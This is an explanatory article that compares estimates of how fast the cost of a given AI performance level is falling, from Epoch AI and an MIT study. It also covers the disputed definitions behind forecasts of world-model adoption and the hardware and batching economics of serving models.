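# Forecasts of World-Model Adoption and of Falling AI Inference Costs

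## What exactly is being predicted?

Two forecasts about artificial intelligence often appear together. One is that world models, AI systems that predict how an environment changes when something acts in it, will soon be standard infrastructure in industries such as robotics and transport. The other is that running AI models will become ten times cheaper again, perhaps several times over. Economists and research groups have produced several data series that track the cost of running AI, using published prices and test scores. No comparable series exists for the adoption of world models, so anyone judging it has to rely on products, trials, purchases and the few deployments that companies disclose. The two forecasts are related because world models also cost money to run.

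Both forecasts depend on loosely used words. "Cheaper" can refer to at least four different costs, and researchers disagree about what a world model is.

### Four costs that go by one name

Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. Its cost includes chips, memory, electricity and computing time, but not the large initial expense of training, as the French technology site Clubic explains in *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Providers usually bill by the token, a small chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Prices are quoted per million tokens. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written. An order of magnitude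 is a factor of ten, so a cost that falls by two orders of magnitude drops to a hundredth of its original level.

Price per token is what a customer pays for a token, whatever the quality of the model. Cost per task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens used to complete one task or answer one question. Fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost per task at which any available model reaches a given score. Provider cost is what the company running the model spends to serve it.

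These can differ widely. In an invented example, three models answer the same set of exam questions, and each has a single price for all its tokens.

| | Old model | New reasoning model | New small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $1 |
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per question | 1 cent | 4 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Score | 60% | 90% | 60% |

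A customer who moves from the old model to the reasoning model pays 80% less per token but four times as much per question, because the new model uses twenty times as many tokens. A customer who accepts a score of 60% can use the small model and pay a tenth of the old cost. Suppose that serving the reasoning model costs its provider $1.50 per million tokens, or 3 cents a question. The provider's margin is then 1 cent a question, so it could cut the price by a quarter without any technical progress.

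Real reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, behave much like the one in the table. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running standard tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available prices. It notes that a reasoning model can cost less per token but more overall.

The research group Epoch AI measures fixed-performance cost, which it calls the "price of thought". Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate it with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% after adjusting for guessing (81.25% of answers right) for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.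 As the Portuguese site Pplware points out in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the measure assumes that users keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, and real users switch less often and so save less.

Provider cost is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. Gundlach and colleagues use the prices of open-weight models as a rough guide. Developers publish these models' trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them, and competition should keep prices close to the cost of computing. These prices seem a reasonable guide to the trend over time, but a weaker one to what a closed model costs its owner today.

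One company announcement can include several of these quantities, each falling by a different amount. In July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price per token by 80%, a factor of five. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that engineering work had helped to lower the cost of serving "the model" by 20%, a factor of 1.25, without saying which model it meant. It also reported that Luna's cost per task was roughly 6% of what models of similar performance cost a year earlier, a factor of about 17.

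### From a yearly rate to a tenfold fall

Forecasters usually give either an annual factor ("three times cheaper every year") or a date for the next tenfold fall. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. If a cost starts at C and divides by r every year, then after t years it stands at C / r^t. It has fallen tenfold when r^t = 10, and taking logarithms gives the time T in years:

T = ln 10 / ln r

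If costs fall by a factor of r = 10 each year, the time T for a tenfold fall is exactly one year. If r = 3, T = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A hundredfold fall takes twice as long in each case if the rate holds. Most of the uncertainty in any forecast of repeated tenfold falls is about whether it will.

The time a tenfold fall in cost takes depends heavily on which cost is measured. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of fixed performance falls 13-fold a year, so a tenfold fall takes about 11 months. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines in posted prices over 2025 and 2026, measured in log points a year, a unit equal to ln r. When the same models were followed from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 23 years. Adjusted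 for the rising quality of the models on sale, the rate was 0.73, and a tenfold fall would take a little over three years. The buyer's cost per completed task had stopped falling, which makes r equal to 1 and ln r equal to zero, so the formula gives no date.

### What counts as a world model

In its simplest form, a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. If a robot's arm is about to push a cup near the edge of a table, the model should predict that the cup will end up on the floor. The robot can use the model to predict the results of several possible pushes and choose one that leaves the cup standing. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts this kind of prediction at the core of the idea. A language model instead predicts what comes next in a text, as the Stanford policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and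 colleagues, 2026) explains.

A hand-written simulator such as MuJoCo or Isaac Sim also computes the next state from the current state and an action. People program its physical rules, whereas a world model learns how things behave from video, sensor recordings and records of actions and their outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. The modern technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and World Labs, the company she co-founded, describes the loop behind it, in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent observes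 the result and acts again. The state is a complete description of the world, including every object and its position and velocity, while an observation is a partial view, such as one frame from a camera. Much of the current dispute is over whether predicting the camera frame is enough.

The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of the term. According to the survey, it still has a fairly precise meaning in reinforcement learning, where it means a learned model of how states change, coupled with a predictor of reward, so that a system can plan by imagining outcomes. But people also apply the term to video generators that do not represent actions, to language models whose internal workings may or may not capture cause and effect, and to specialised simulators in medicine and climate science. The survey proposes separating "predictive world models", which forecast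 the results of actions and support decisions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic images or other sensory data and may not respond to actions.

The most consequential disagreement is probably over whether a world model must take actions as input. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robot manipulation, cites two definitions. Hafner and colleagues define a world model by its ability to make predictions conditioned on actions, and it predicts a compressed internal representation that need not be a picture. The chip company NVIDIA's definition centres on learning how an environment behaves and generating video of it. In its own explainer, *What Is a World Model?*, NVIDIA requires a world model to represent how an environment changes, and only "ideally" how actions affect it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) formally defines a world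 model as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, with no term for actions.

That definition also limits world models to the physical world, while *Agentic World Modeling* records uses of the term for simulated websites and social settings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), defines the term even more broadly, as any persistent, updatable internal representation of entities in "some slice of the world". His definition does not appear to require prediction.

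Li's essay sorts systems by their output: renderers produce pictures, simulators produce the underlying state, and planners produce actions. These categories are useful, but sources apply them inconsistently. World Labs presents its product Marble, which generates explorable 3D scenes, as a first move into simulators, but the Stanford brief, which Li co-wrote a month later, lists Marble among the renderers. NVIDIA says that Gaussian splats, a way of storing a 3D scene and one of the formats Marble produces, are not world models.

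Some of these definitions come from companies with a commercial interest in the term. World Labs, for example, sells world-model products and announced in September 2026, on its *Research & Insights* page, that it was joining the chipmaker AMD. A July 2026 commentary on the Chinese site TMTPost, *人人都在喊的世界模型，正在成为AI最大的“概念筐”*, whose title calls the world model AI's biggest catch-all, argues that each industry defines the term to suit what it sells. Video companies mean the generation of interactive scenes, robot makers a model of the objects an arm handles, carmakers the prediction of traffic, and NVIDIA a general platform for all of them. Performance measures also differ, with video developers reporting visual realism, robotics firms how often a grasp succeeds, and driving companies errors in predicted paths and how often a human has to take over. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* (2026) still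 called the lack of a precise, shared definition a fundamental obstacle to research.

The dispute matters for forecasting because the definition of a world model can determine whether a forecast has come true. TMTPost counts occupancy networks as world models and says they are already standard in advanced driver-assistance systems, naming Tesla, XPeng and Li Auto. An occupancy network uses a car's cameras to work out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and which are free. By that definition, the adoption forecast has already come true in one sector. If a world model has to predict what other cars will do next, a map of free space does not qualify by itself, and it remains open whether the forecast has come true.

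A reasonable middle course for counting adopters is to require a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action taken in it. This definition includes small planning models that don't generate images, as well as world action models, which predict both the future scene and the movements a robot should make. It excludes hand-written simulators and static 3D scenes. Video generators that ignore actions are borderline cases and are best listed separately.

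### When a technology is standard infrastructure

Zhang and colleagues suggest that world models "could become shared infrastructure" on which smaller organisations build, much as cloud services supply computing to firms without their own data centres. A workable test of whether this has happened is whether most organisations in a named sector use world models in routine production, rather than in trials or research, and would suffer a real loss without them.

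Electricity in hospitals easily qualifies as infrastructure. The sector is clearly defined, wards and operating theatres use power every hour of the day, practically every hospital in a rich country does so, and hospitals keep backup generators because losing power would endanger patients. A robot maker that has licensed a world model but is still trying it out in a laboratory does not meet the condition of routine use. If most robot makers used a world model daily but could easily return to a hand-written simulator within a week, world models would be popular but not infrastructure. Being hard to do without may be the most difficult condition for world models to meet, since NVIDIA itself describes them as typically complementing simulation engines, not replacing them. "Majority" also needs careful definition in concentrated industries, where three large firms can account for most of the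 output but only a small share of the companies.

A forecast can be scored only if someone can check on a given day whether it came true. Many statements about world models can't be checked this way. World Labs closes its essay by predicting that the merging of renderers, simulators and planners will "reshape" the relationship between machine intelligence and the physical world, but it gives no date and no minimum amount of reshaping. The Stanford authors write "could", which is compatible with any outcome. A date alone does not help much either. TMTPost expects at least three to five more years of continued evolution, and it is hard to imagine what would count as a miss.

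A forecast can be scored if people who disagree about it beforehand can agree afterwards on who was right. For adoption, such a forecast might be that by the end of 2029, more than half of the companies selling warehouse robots in the United States will use a learned, action-conditioned world model in routine production, and would have to delay or withdraw products without it. For cost, it might be that by December 2028, the cheapest available model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond will cost less than a tenth as much per question as the cheapest such model did in December 2026.

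## How fast has the cost of a given level of AI performance fallen?

By recent estimates, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. *The plunging price of thought*, the full Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates a 13-fold annual fall, while Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate a 5- to 10-fold fall. In an earlier Epoch estimate, from 2025, the cost of reaching one test score fell about 900-fold in a year. These estimates differ mostly because each group counted different things over different months.

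### Finding the cheapest way to reach a score

A model usually scores higher when it writes more tokens before answering, so the same model can reach different scores at different costs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines the relevant quantity as "expenditure at fixed score". If s(x) is the score a model reaches at x dollars per question, its cost for a target score S is the smallest x at which s(x) reaches S. A model that can't reach S at any expenditure has no such cost. Fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost of reaching S among all the models on sale at the time.

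Emberson and Roodman needed a curve of this kind for each model, but an ordinary benchmark run gives only one point on it. They estimated the rest by simulating smaller token budgets, calculating roughly how the model would have scored if it had to answer after fewer tokens. For example, suppose a new model scores 90% at 40 cents a question, and would still score 80% at 10 cents if it stopped after a quarter of its tokens. Someone who recorded only the full run would miss the second option and might name a more expensive model as the cheapest at 80%.

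They applied the method to five benchmarks, which Pplware lists. Two test mathematics: OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Two others, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles, are based on games. The fifth is GPQA Diamond, a science exam. All five data series begin in 2023.

The quarterly falls and annual factors below come from Roodman and Bye's summary of the report. The last column converts each annual factor into the time a tenfold fall takes.

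| | Fall per quarter | Times cheaper per year | Time to a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 47% | 13 | 11 months |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 | 12–14 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 9–10 months |
| Score just reached | 66% | 75 | 6 months |
| Same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 18 months |

The annual factors come from compounding the quarterly falls. A fall of 47% leaves 53% of the cost, so four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, which is roughly a thirteenth. Compounding also magnifies small differences between quarterly rates. Mathematics and games are only about ten percentage points apart per quarter, but over a year costs fall by about twice as large a factor in mathematics.

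Roodman and Bye say the 13-fold rate has held for five years, but the benchmark data cover only about the last three. For the earlier period, back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released its model GPT-3, Roodman and Bye rely on what they call coarser evidence, so the claim is better supported for the last three years.

Costs have also fallen less evenly than the averages suggest. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes charts in which costs on GPQA Diamond repeatedly fell quickly and then stayed flat for a while, whereas costs on OTIS Mock AIME fell more steadily. Costs on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped steeply in the middle of the year. Some of this unevenness comes from the measure itself, because the price of a score falls only when somebody releases a cheaper model that reaches it or cuts the price of an existing one. A forecast for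 one score over one year could therefore be much too high or too low even if the long-run rate were exactly right.

### One score in detail

Epoch's main example is the fall in cost from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna at a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for guessing. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets 25% right. Epoch rescales the results so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect paper as 100%. A score of 75% therefore means getting three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%:

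0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125

or 81.25% of answers right. The rounded prices, 30 cents a question for o3 and 0.04 cents for Luna, give a ratio of 750, and Roodman and Bye report 725.

A 725-fold fall in 18 months equals about 80-fold a year, six times Epoch's average rate. The example is real but far from typical, and treating it as a trend would greatly overstate the rate of decline in Epoch's figures.

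There is also some doubt about o3's release date. Roodman and Bye give it as 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists 16 April 2025. OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, on 31 January, so the summary may have used that model's date by mistake. With the April date, the same 725-fold fall took a little over 15 months, and the annual rate rises above 150-fold.

The Luna figure probably also includes a recent price cut. At OpenAI's prices after its 80% cut in July 2026, 0.04 cents buys about 330 output tokens, ignoring the cost of reading the question. At the earlier prices, which were five times higher, it would have bought fewer than 70, very few for working through a PhD-level question. If Epoch did use the lower price, that cut alone accounts for a factor of five out of the 725.

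### Falls slow down as a score gets older

The cost of achieving a given score falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, equivalent to a 75-fold fall a year. Two years later, the cost falls by about 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. These rates are averages over all five benchmarks, and according to Pplware this slowdown appears in three of them.

This slowdown depends on how long ago a score was first reached, not on the calendar date, so it doesn't show that AI in general is getting cheaper more slowly. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could mean progress is slowing. But as long as developers keep reaching new scores, the costs of those scores will be falling fast, and the average rate of decline across all scores can stay the same. That average would drop if new records became rare, because the existing scores would all be getting older.

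Roodman and Bye suggest that costs may fall early on because the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium, and then competitors catch up and engineers find cheaper ways to do the same thing. They did not test this idea. It seems plausible, but it does not show how much of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and how much from better technology.

For a forecaster, how long models have had an ability may matter more than the headline average. Suppose the rate of decline, measured in log points, slows evenly from its initial value to its later one over two years, a simplifying assumption that Epoch does not make. The cost of achieving a newly reached score would then fall tenfold in about seven months and around 350-fold in two years. After that, at 4.7-fold a year, the next tenfold fall would take 18 months. "Ten times cheaper within a year" is therefore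 a fairly safe prediction for an ability models have only just gained, but a poor one for an ability they already had in 2024.

### The MIT regression

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They fitted a single equation to many models, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest option at each score.

The study's prices come from old price lists published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and saved by the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. The lists run from April 2024 to November 2025. The token counts come from Epoch's benchmark runs. Each time a model's price changed, it was entered again as a new data point. The GPQA Diamond dataset has 138 data points from 93 models.

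The equation is

log(price) = b0 + b1 × logit(score) + b2 × t + error

where "price" is the cost of running the whole benchmark and t is time in years. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%, which seems right for an exam where the last few questions are the hardest. The term b1 captures how much more a better score costs at any one time. What remains is b2, the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. If b2 is −1.67, for example, each year multiplies the price by e^(−1.67), or 0.19, and the same score becomes 5.3 times cheaper.

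Gundlach and colleagues ran this analysis on three benchmarks. The third, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Data points | Times cheaper per year, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
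| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 13 | 1.6 |

The paper summarises these as falls of five to ten times a year. The intervals are wide, and for SWE-bench Verified the data are consistent with no fall. In the last column, which covers all models, including those that were poor value, costs fell noticeably more slowly. The paper suggests that developers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not test. That is reasonable, but it means the higher figures describe costs for a buyer who always chooses the best-value model.

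A single rate of price decline for all performance levels is a simplification. The paper sorts models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fits a separate price trend to each. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes eight months in the highest band and more than four years in the lowest. The trend fitted the 40–60% band badly because prices there dropped suddenly, which the paper attributes to competition.

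This spread seems to reflect the same slowdown that Epoch found. Models mostly reached the high scores recently and the low scores years ago, so a study covering 20 months can hardly separate the effect of difficulty from that of age. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of strong models may have had more technical savings available, but based on Epoch's figures, age alone could produce much the same pattern. The two explanations have different implications for today's hardest problems. If age is the cause, the cost of solving them will also be falling slowly in a few years.

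The MIT group's estimate of five to ten and Epoch's later estimate of thirteen are closer than they seem. Epoch's rate for mathematics, 16 to 19, is inside the MIT interval for OTIS Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond, the top of the MIT interval is 11.5, a little below Epoch's overall average. The MIT data also stop in November 2025, so they miss both GPT-5.6 Luna and the steep drop on FrontierMath in 2026. The simulated token budgets may account for some of the remaining difference. They let a strong new model compete at scores below the one it got in its full run, which probably helps recent reasoning models most because they have the most tokens to save.

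### Why Epoch's 2025 estimate was so much higher

Epoch AI had published a simpler estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues in 2025, which tracked the price per token at a fixed benchmark score. On each of six benchmarks, they set a threshold at each new record score. For each threshold, they listed the successively cheaper models that scored at least as high and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and threshold, with a median of 50-fold.

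GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond illustrates the method. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over tokens read and written. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 26-fold a year. Epoch reported 40-fold a year, based on a line fitted to these two models and four in between. With so few data points, using the fitted line instead of the two endpoints raises the estimate by about half.

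The fastest rate, 900-fold, appears to be for GPT-4o's score on the same exam. It is based on even less data: four prices, the minimum the researchers would accept, falling from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. They warned at the time that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

According to a widely circulated figure from Stanford's AI Index, quoted by PYMNTS, the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is about 21-fold a year. Epoch's table contains the same two prices on the same dates, so the Stanford figure is best treated as one line of the 2025 data and adds little independent confirmation.

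Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower result. They counted tokens as well as the price of each token, they had several times more models per benchmark, and their data began later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early phase.

Counting tokens is right in principle, and Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis because they use so many. Token counts can also fall, since developers can train a model to be brief. Epoch notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. For the models it did include, Epoch checked whether token counts made a difference. The largest gap it found was between a 400-fold fall in price per token and a 200-fold fall in the cost of running the test. That factor of two is too small to explain the difference between 50 and 5.

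The argument that costs fell fastest in the early years is weaker. When Epoch excluded data from before January 2024 from its 2025 estimate, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. It should have dropped if the early declines had been faster.

The number of models probably matters more, as does the period measured. The 2025 thresholds were new records, and some of the series covered only the next seven or eight months. Epoch worked out only later that costs fall fastest in those months, at around 75-fold a year according to the 2026 report. A series that starts at a new record and ends soon afterwards will therefore mostly capture the fastest decline. The 2025 figures may have been accurate for that brief phase, but it would be a mistake to read them as a lasting annual rate.

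### Do cheaper scores mean cheaper ability?

All of these measurements treat two models with the same score as equally good. Developers can break this assumption by training a model on questions like those in the test, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". A small, cheap model might then match a larger one on GPQA Diamond but be much worse at the chemistry a customer needs, so the measured cost would fall even though that ability had not become cheaper.

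Epoch acknowledged the problem in its 2025 analysis and said that training for the tests seemed to have become more common since 2024. The fastest price falls it found also began after January 2024. This timing is what one would expect if some of the fall came from such training, but it isn't proof by itself, because many real improvements arrived in the same period.

For its 2026 report, Epoch built random elements into some of its tests to make them hard to train for, and costs fell faster on the tests without this protection, according to Tom's Hardware. Costs fell most slowly on the two games, so those are presumably the protected tests. If so, a rate of 7- to 10-fold a year may be closer to the true rate for abilities that models haven't been trained to show off. But the gap between the rates for games and mathematics is only a rough guide to how much benchmaxxing there is, because the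 two differ in other ways and developers have worked hard to make models good at mathematics for its own sake. Even the lower rate is very fast. Emberson and Roodman regard a rapid fall as beyond dispute, but they warn readers not to take their numbers as exact.

Random error biases the result in the same direction. Epoch's 2025 analysis put the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around three percentage points. A cheap model whose true performance is just below a threshold will sometimes score just above it by chance, and the method then records it as the cheapest model at that level. A cheap model that falls below the threshold by chance is left out of the series. The more cheap models there are, the more likely it is that at least one will score above the threshold by chance. Neither Epoch nor the MIT group estimates the size of this effect. It is probably small compared with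 a tenfold fall, but it could matter for short series.

The choice of threshold can distort the estimate more. Researchers who pick a score after seeing the data can find almost any rate they like. In the MIT data for OTIS Mock AIME, models costing 10 cents matched what $1 models had scored about three months earlier. Compounded over a year, that would be a 10,000-fold fall, compared with 11.7-fold from the full regression on the same benchmark. The best protection is to use every score and publish the method. Gundlach and colleagues' regression draws on the whole range of scores, and both groups have released their data and code. Averaging still involves judgement, and Emberson and Roodman say there are several reasonable ways to do it.

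The MIT group's estimate of how fast prices fell is probably a little too high because it leaves out cases where a model's price went up. The group excluded these cases on the grounds that they usually occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. That may well be the cause, but customers who depended on the old model would still have had to pay more.

### Do prices show what it costs to run a model?

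A provider can lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, or a loss. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, asked how the curve would look if Epoch added AI companies' losses to their prices, and expected it to be much flatter. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes the related point that if prices fell because the premium on new abilities disappeared, the cost of producing the answers may not have fallen as fast.

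Selling at a loss can distort the level of prices at any one time, but it is harder to see how it could produce the trend. A company that starts charging half of what it costs to serve a model halves its price only once. To produce a 13-fold annual fall for two years with no technical progress, it would have to end up charging a 169th of its costs, and investors probably would not fund losses that large. The objection is much stronger over a few months, when a single cut can lower prices by a factor of five.

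Open-weight models offer a way to check, since competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that any firm charging well above its costs invites others to undercut it.

Gundlach and colleagues found a 4.6-fold annual fall on GPQA Diamond for the best-value open-weight models and a 5.3-fold fall for all best-value models, so shrinking margins seem to explain little of the fall on that exam. On OTIS Mock AIME the figures were 4.7 and 11.7, so either margins shrank a lot or closed models improved faster at mathematics. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold, with an interval that includes no change. Epoch's 2025 analysis also found no clear evidence of falling profit margins. A four- to fivefold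 annual fall in the cost of serving the best-value models seems well supported, but anything above that is less certain.

### Long tasks are mostly missing

Epoch's five benchmarks consist of exam questions and puzzles. Companies increasingly use AI for work that takes hours and many steps, such as writing and testing software, but there is little good evidence on how fast the cost of that work has fallen. One reason may be that, under METR's definition, a fixed score has no cost until some model can reach it, so the data for hard tasks cover only a short period. Another is that testing is expensive. A single run of SWE-bench Verified can now cost thousands of dollars with some models.

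SWE-bench Verified is the closest thing to a long task in either study, but the MIT group had only 13 data points there for its best-value models. Providers charge a reduced rate for text a model has already read, and these charges make up a large share of the bill on SWE-bench Verified because a model working on software rereads the same files many times. The group could find no record of past reduced rates, so it used current ones throughout.

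Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who signs as Mira, argues that the gap is more than missing data. Besides the model's answer, the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, the software that keeps the model on track, and the person who checks the result before anyone relies on it. Mira expects this total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Neither study measures these additional costs, but the argument is sound in principle. If checking a piece of work costs $5 and the model's share falls from $5 to nothing, the total only halves.

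For software work, the MIT interval for how much costs fall each year runs from a factor of 0.7 to a factor of 32. At the low end, the cost of a given result would rise by almost half each year, and at the high end it would fall faster than Epoch's average for mathematics. The 13-fold rate is based on exams and puzzles, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation.

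## What makes inference cheaper, and how much further can each source go?

Inference becomes cheaper when developers find more efficient algorithms, when chips improve, and when companies accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributed to the price falls of 2024 and 2025, and found that algorithms probably contributed most, cutting costs about threefold a year. This breakdown matters for forecasting because a company can give up its profit margin only once, while algorithms and chips may keep improving.

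### Splitting the fall into three parts

The method uses the prices of open-weight models as a proxy for providers' costs. If prices across all models fall faster than open-weight prices, the difference roughly measures how much margins have shrunk. Gundlach and colleagues then divide the fall in open-weight prices by the yearly improvement in hardware and attribute what is left to algorithms.

For the best-value models, the yearly factors multiply as follows:

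GPQA Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

OTIS Mock AIME: 11.7 ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

The two estimates for algorithms are close, but both are uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. "Algorithms" here covers everything the other two factors don't explain, including better training data, new model designs and improved serving software. It would also include any gains from training models specifically for the tests.

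Gundlach and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in the hardware factor. They assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title of their source, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis by Robi Rahman, gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would raise the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts the hardware trend since 2023 at 49% a year, which would bring the estimate for algorithms back down to 3.1, so neither correction changes the conclusion.

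Other assumptions are harder to check. Hosts may charge a markup for speed or a good reputation, although a constant markup would not affect the trend. Some of the factor of 2.5 attributed to competition on OTIS Mock AIME may instead reflect faster technical progress in closed models. The threefold rate applies only to best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the remainder on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean that algorithms made a given score slightly more expensive.

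In an earlier paper, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the prices of old and new open-weight models at a single time in 2025, when hosts were running all of them on current hardware. This removes most of the hardware effect without having to estimate it. Depending on the statistical method, the price of a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 3- to 12-fold for each year later that a model was released, and the low end matches the later study.

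The later study also describes its result as similar to a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for hardware. If that figure covers the whole two years, as the wording suggests, it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year, which makes the comparison weaker support for the study's result.

### What a provider pays for a token

A simple formula connects the various sources of savings:

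provider cost per token = hardware and power cost per hour / tokens served per hour

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) puts the total cost of a GB300, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, at $2.31 an hour. On the results page NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, 288 of these chips together produce 2,494,310 tokens a second with the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. That is about 8,660 tokens a second for each chip, or 31.2 million an hour, so the cost per million tokens is

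$2.31 / 31.2 = $0.074

or a little over 7 cents. If customers send only enough work to fill 60% of that capacity, the same hourly cost is spread over fewer tokens and the figure rises to about 12 cents. This is a rough guide, since the hourly cost and the throughput come from different tests, and it leaves out staff, research and the cost of training the model.

Most of the techniques below let a chip serve more tokens per hour. Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens a task needs, so it lowers the cost per task but not the cost per token.

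### Batching, caching and drafting ahead

To handle a request to a language model, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and caches intermediate results for each token. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Before each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. Batching serves many users together so that they share each read of the parameters.

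Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes to generate output on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Generating 1,000 tokens for each user takes 1,000 readings, or about 870 milliseconds, however many users share them. Reading each user's own cache adds half a millisecond per user. Arithmetic, including prefill for 8,000-token prompts, takes 1.5 milliseconds per user and can run at the same time as the reading, so the total time is the longer of the two.

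| Users served together | Time for 1,000 tokens each (seconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Relative cost per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 1.8 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 | 667,000 | 1.0 |

Cost per token falls sixfold between 100 and 869 users, then stops falling because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, batching stops lowering the cost at about 130 users. These figures are idealised, and when Epoch AI calibrated its model against real tests, its estimate for a full rack dropped by more than a third.

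Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports benchmark results from MLCommons, an industry testing body, that also show the trade-off between cost and speed. A system built on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. If both runs used the same hardware, each token cost 61 times as much in the five-request run. But each user in that run got 161 tokens a second instead of 32, and one in ten waited more than 0.2 seconds for the first token, compared with more than 9.2 seconds in the busy run. Batching therefore saves a lot, but the saving is limited because a busy provider probably has most of it already and a customer who wants fast answers has to give some of it up.

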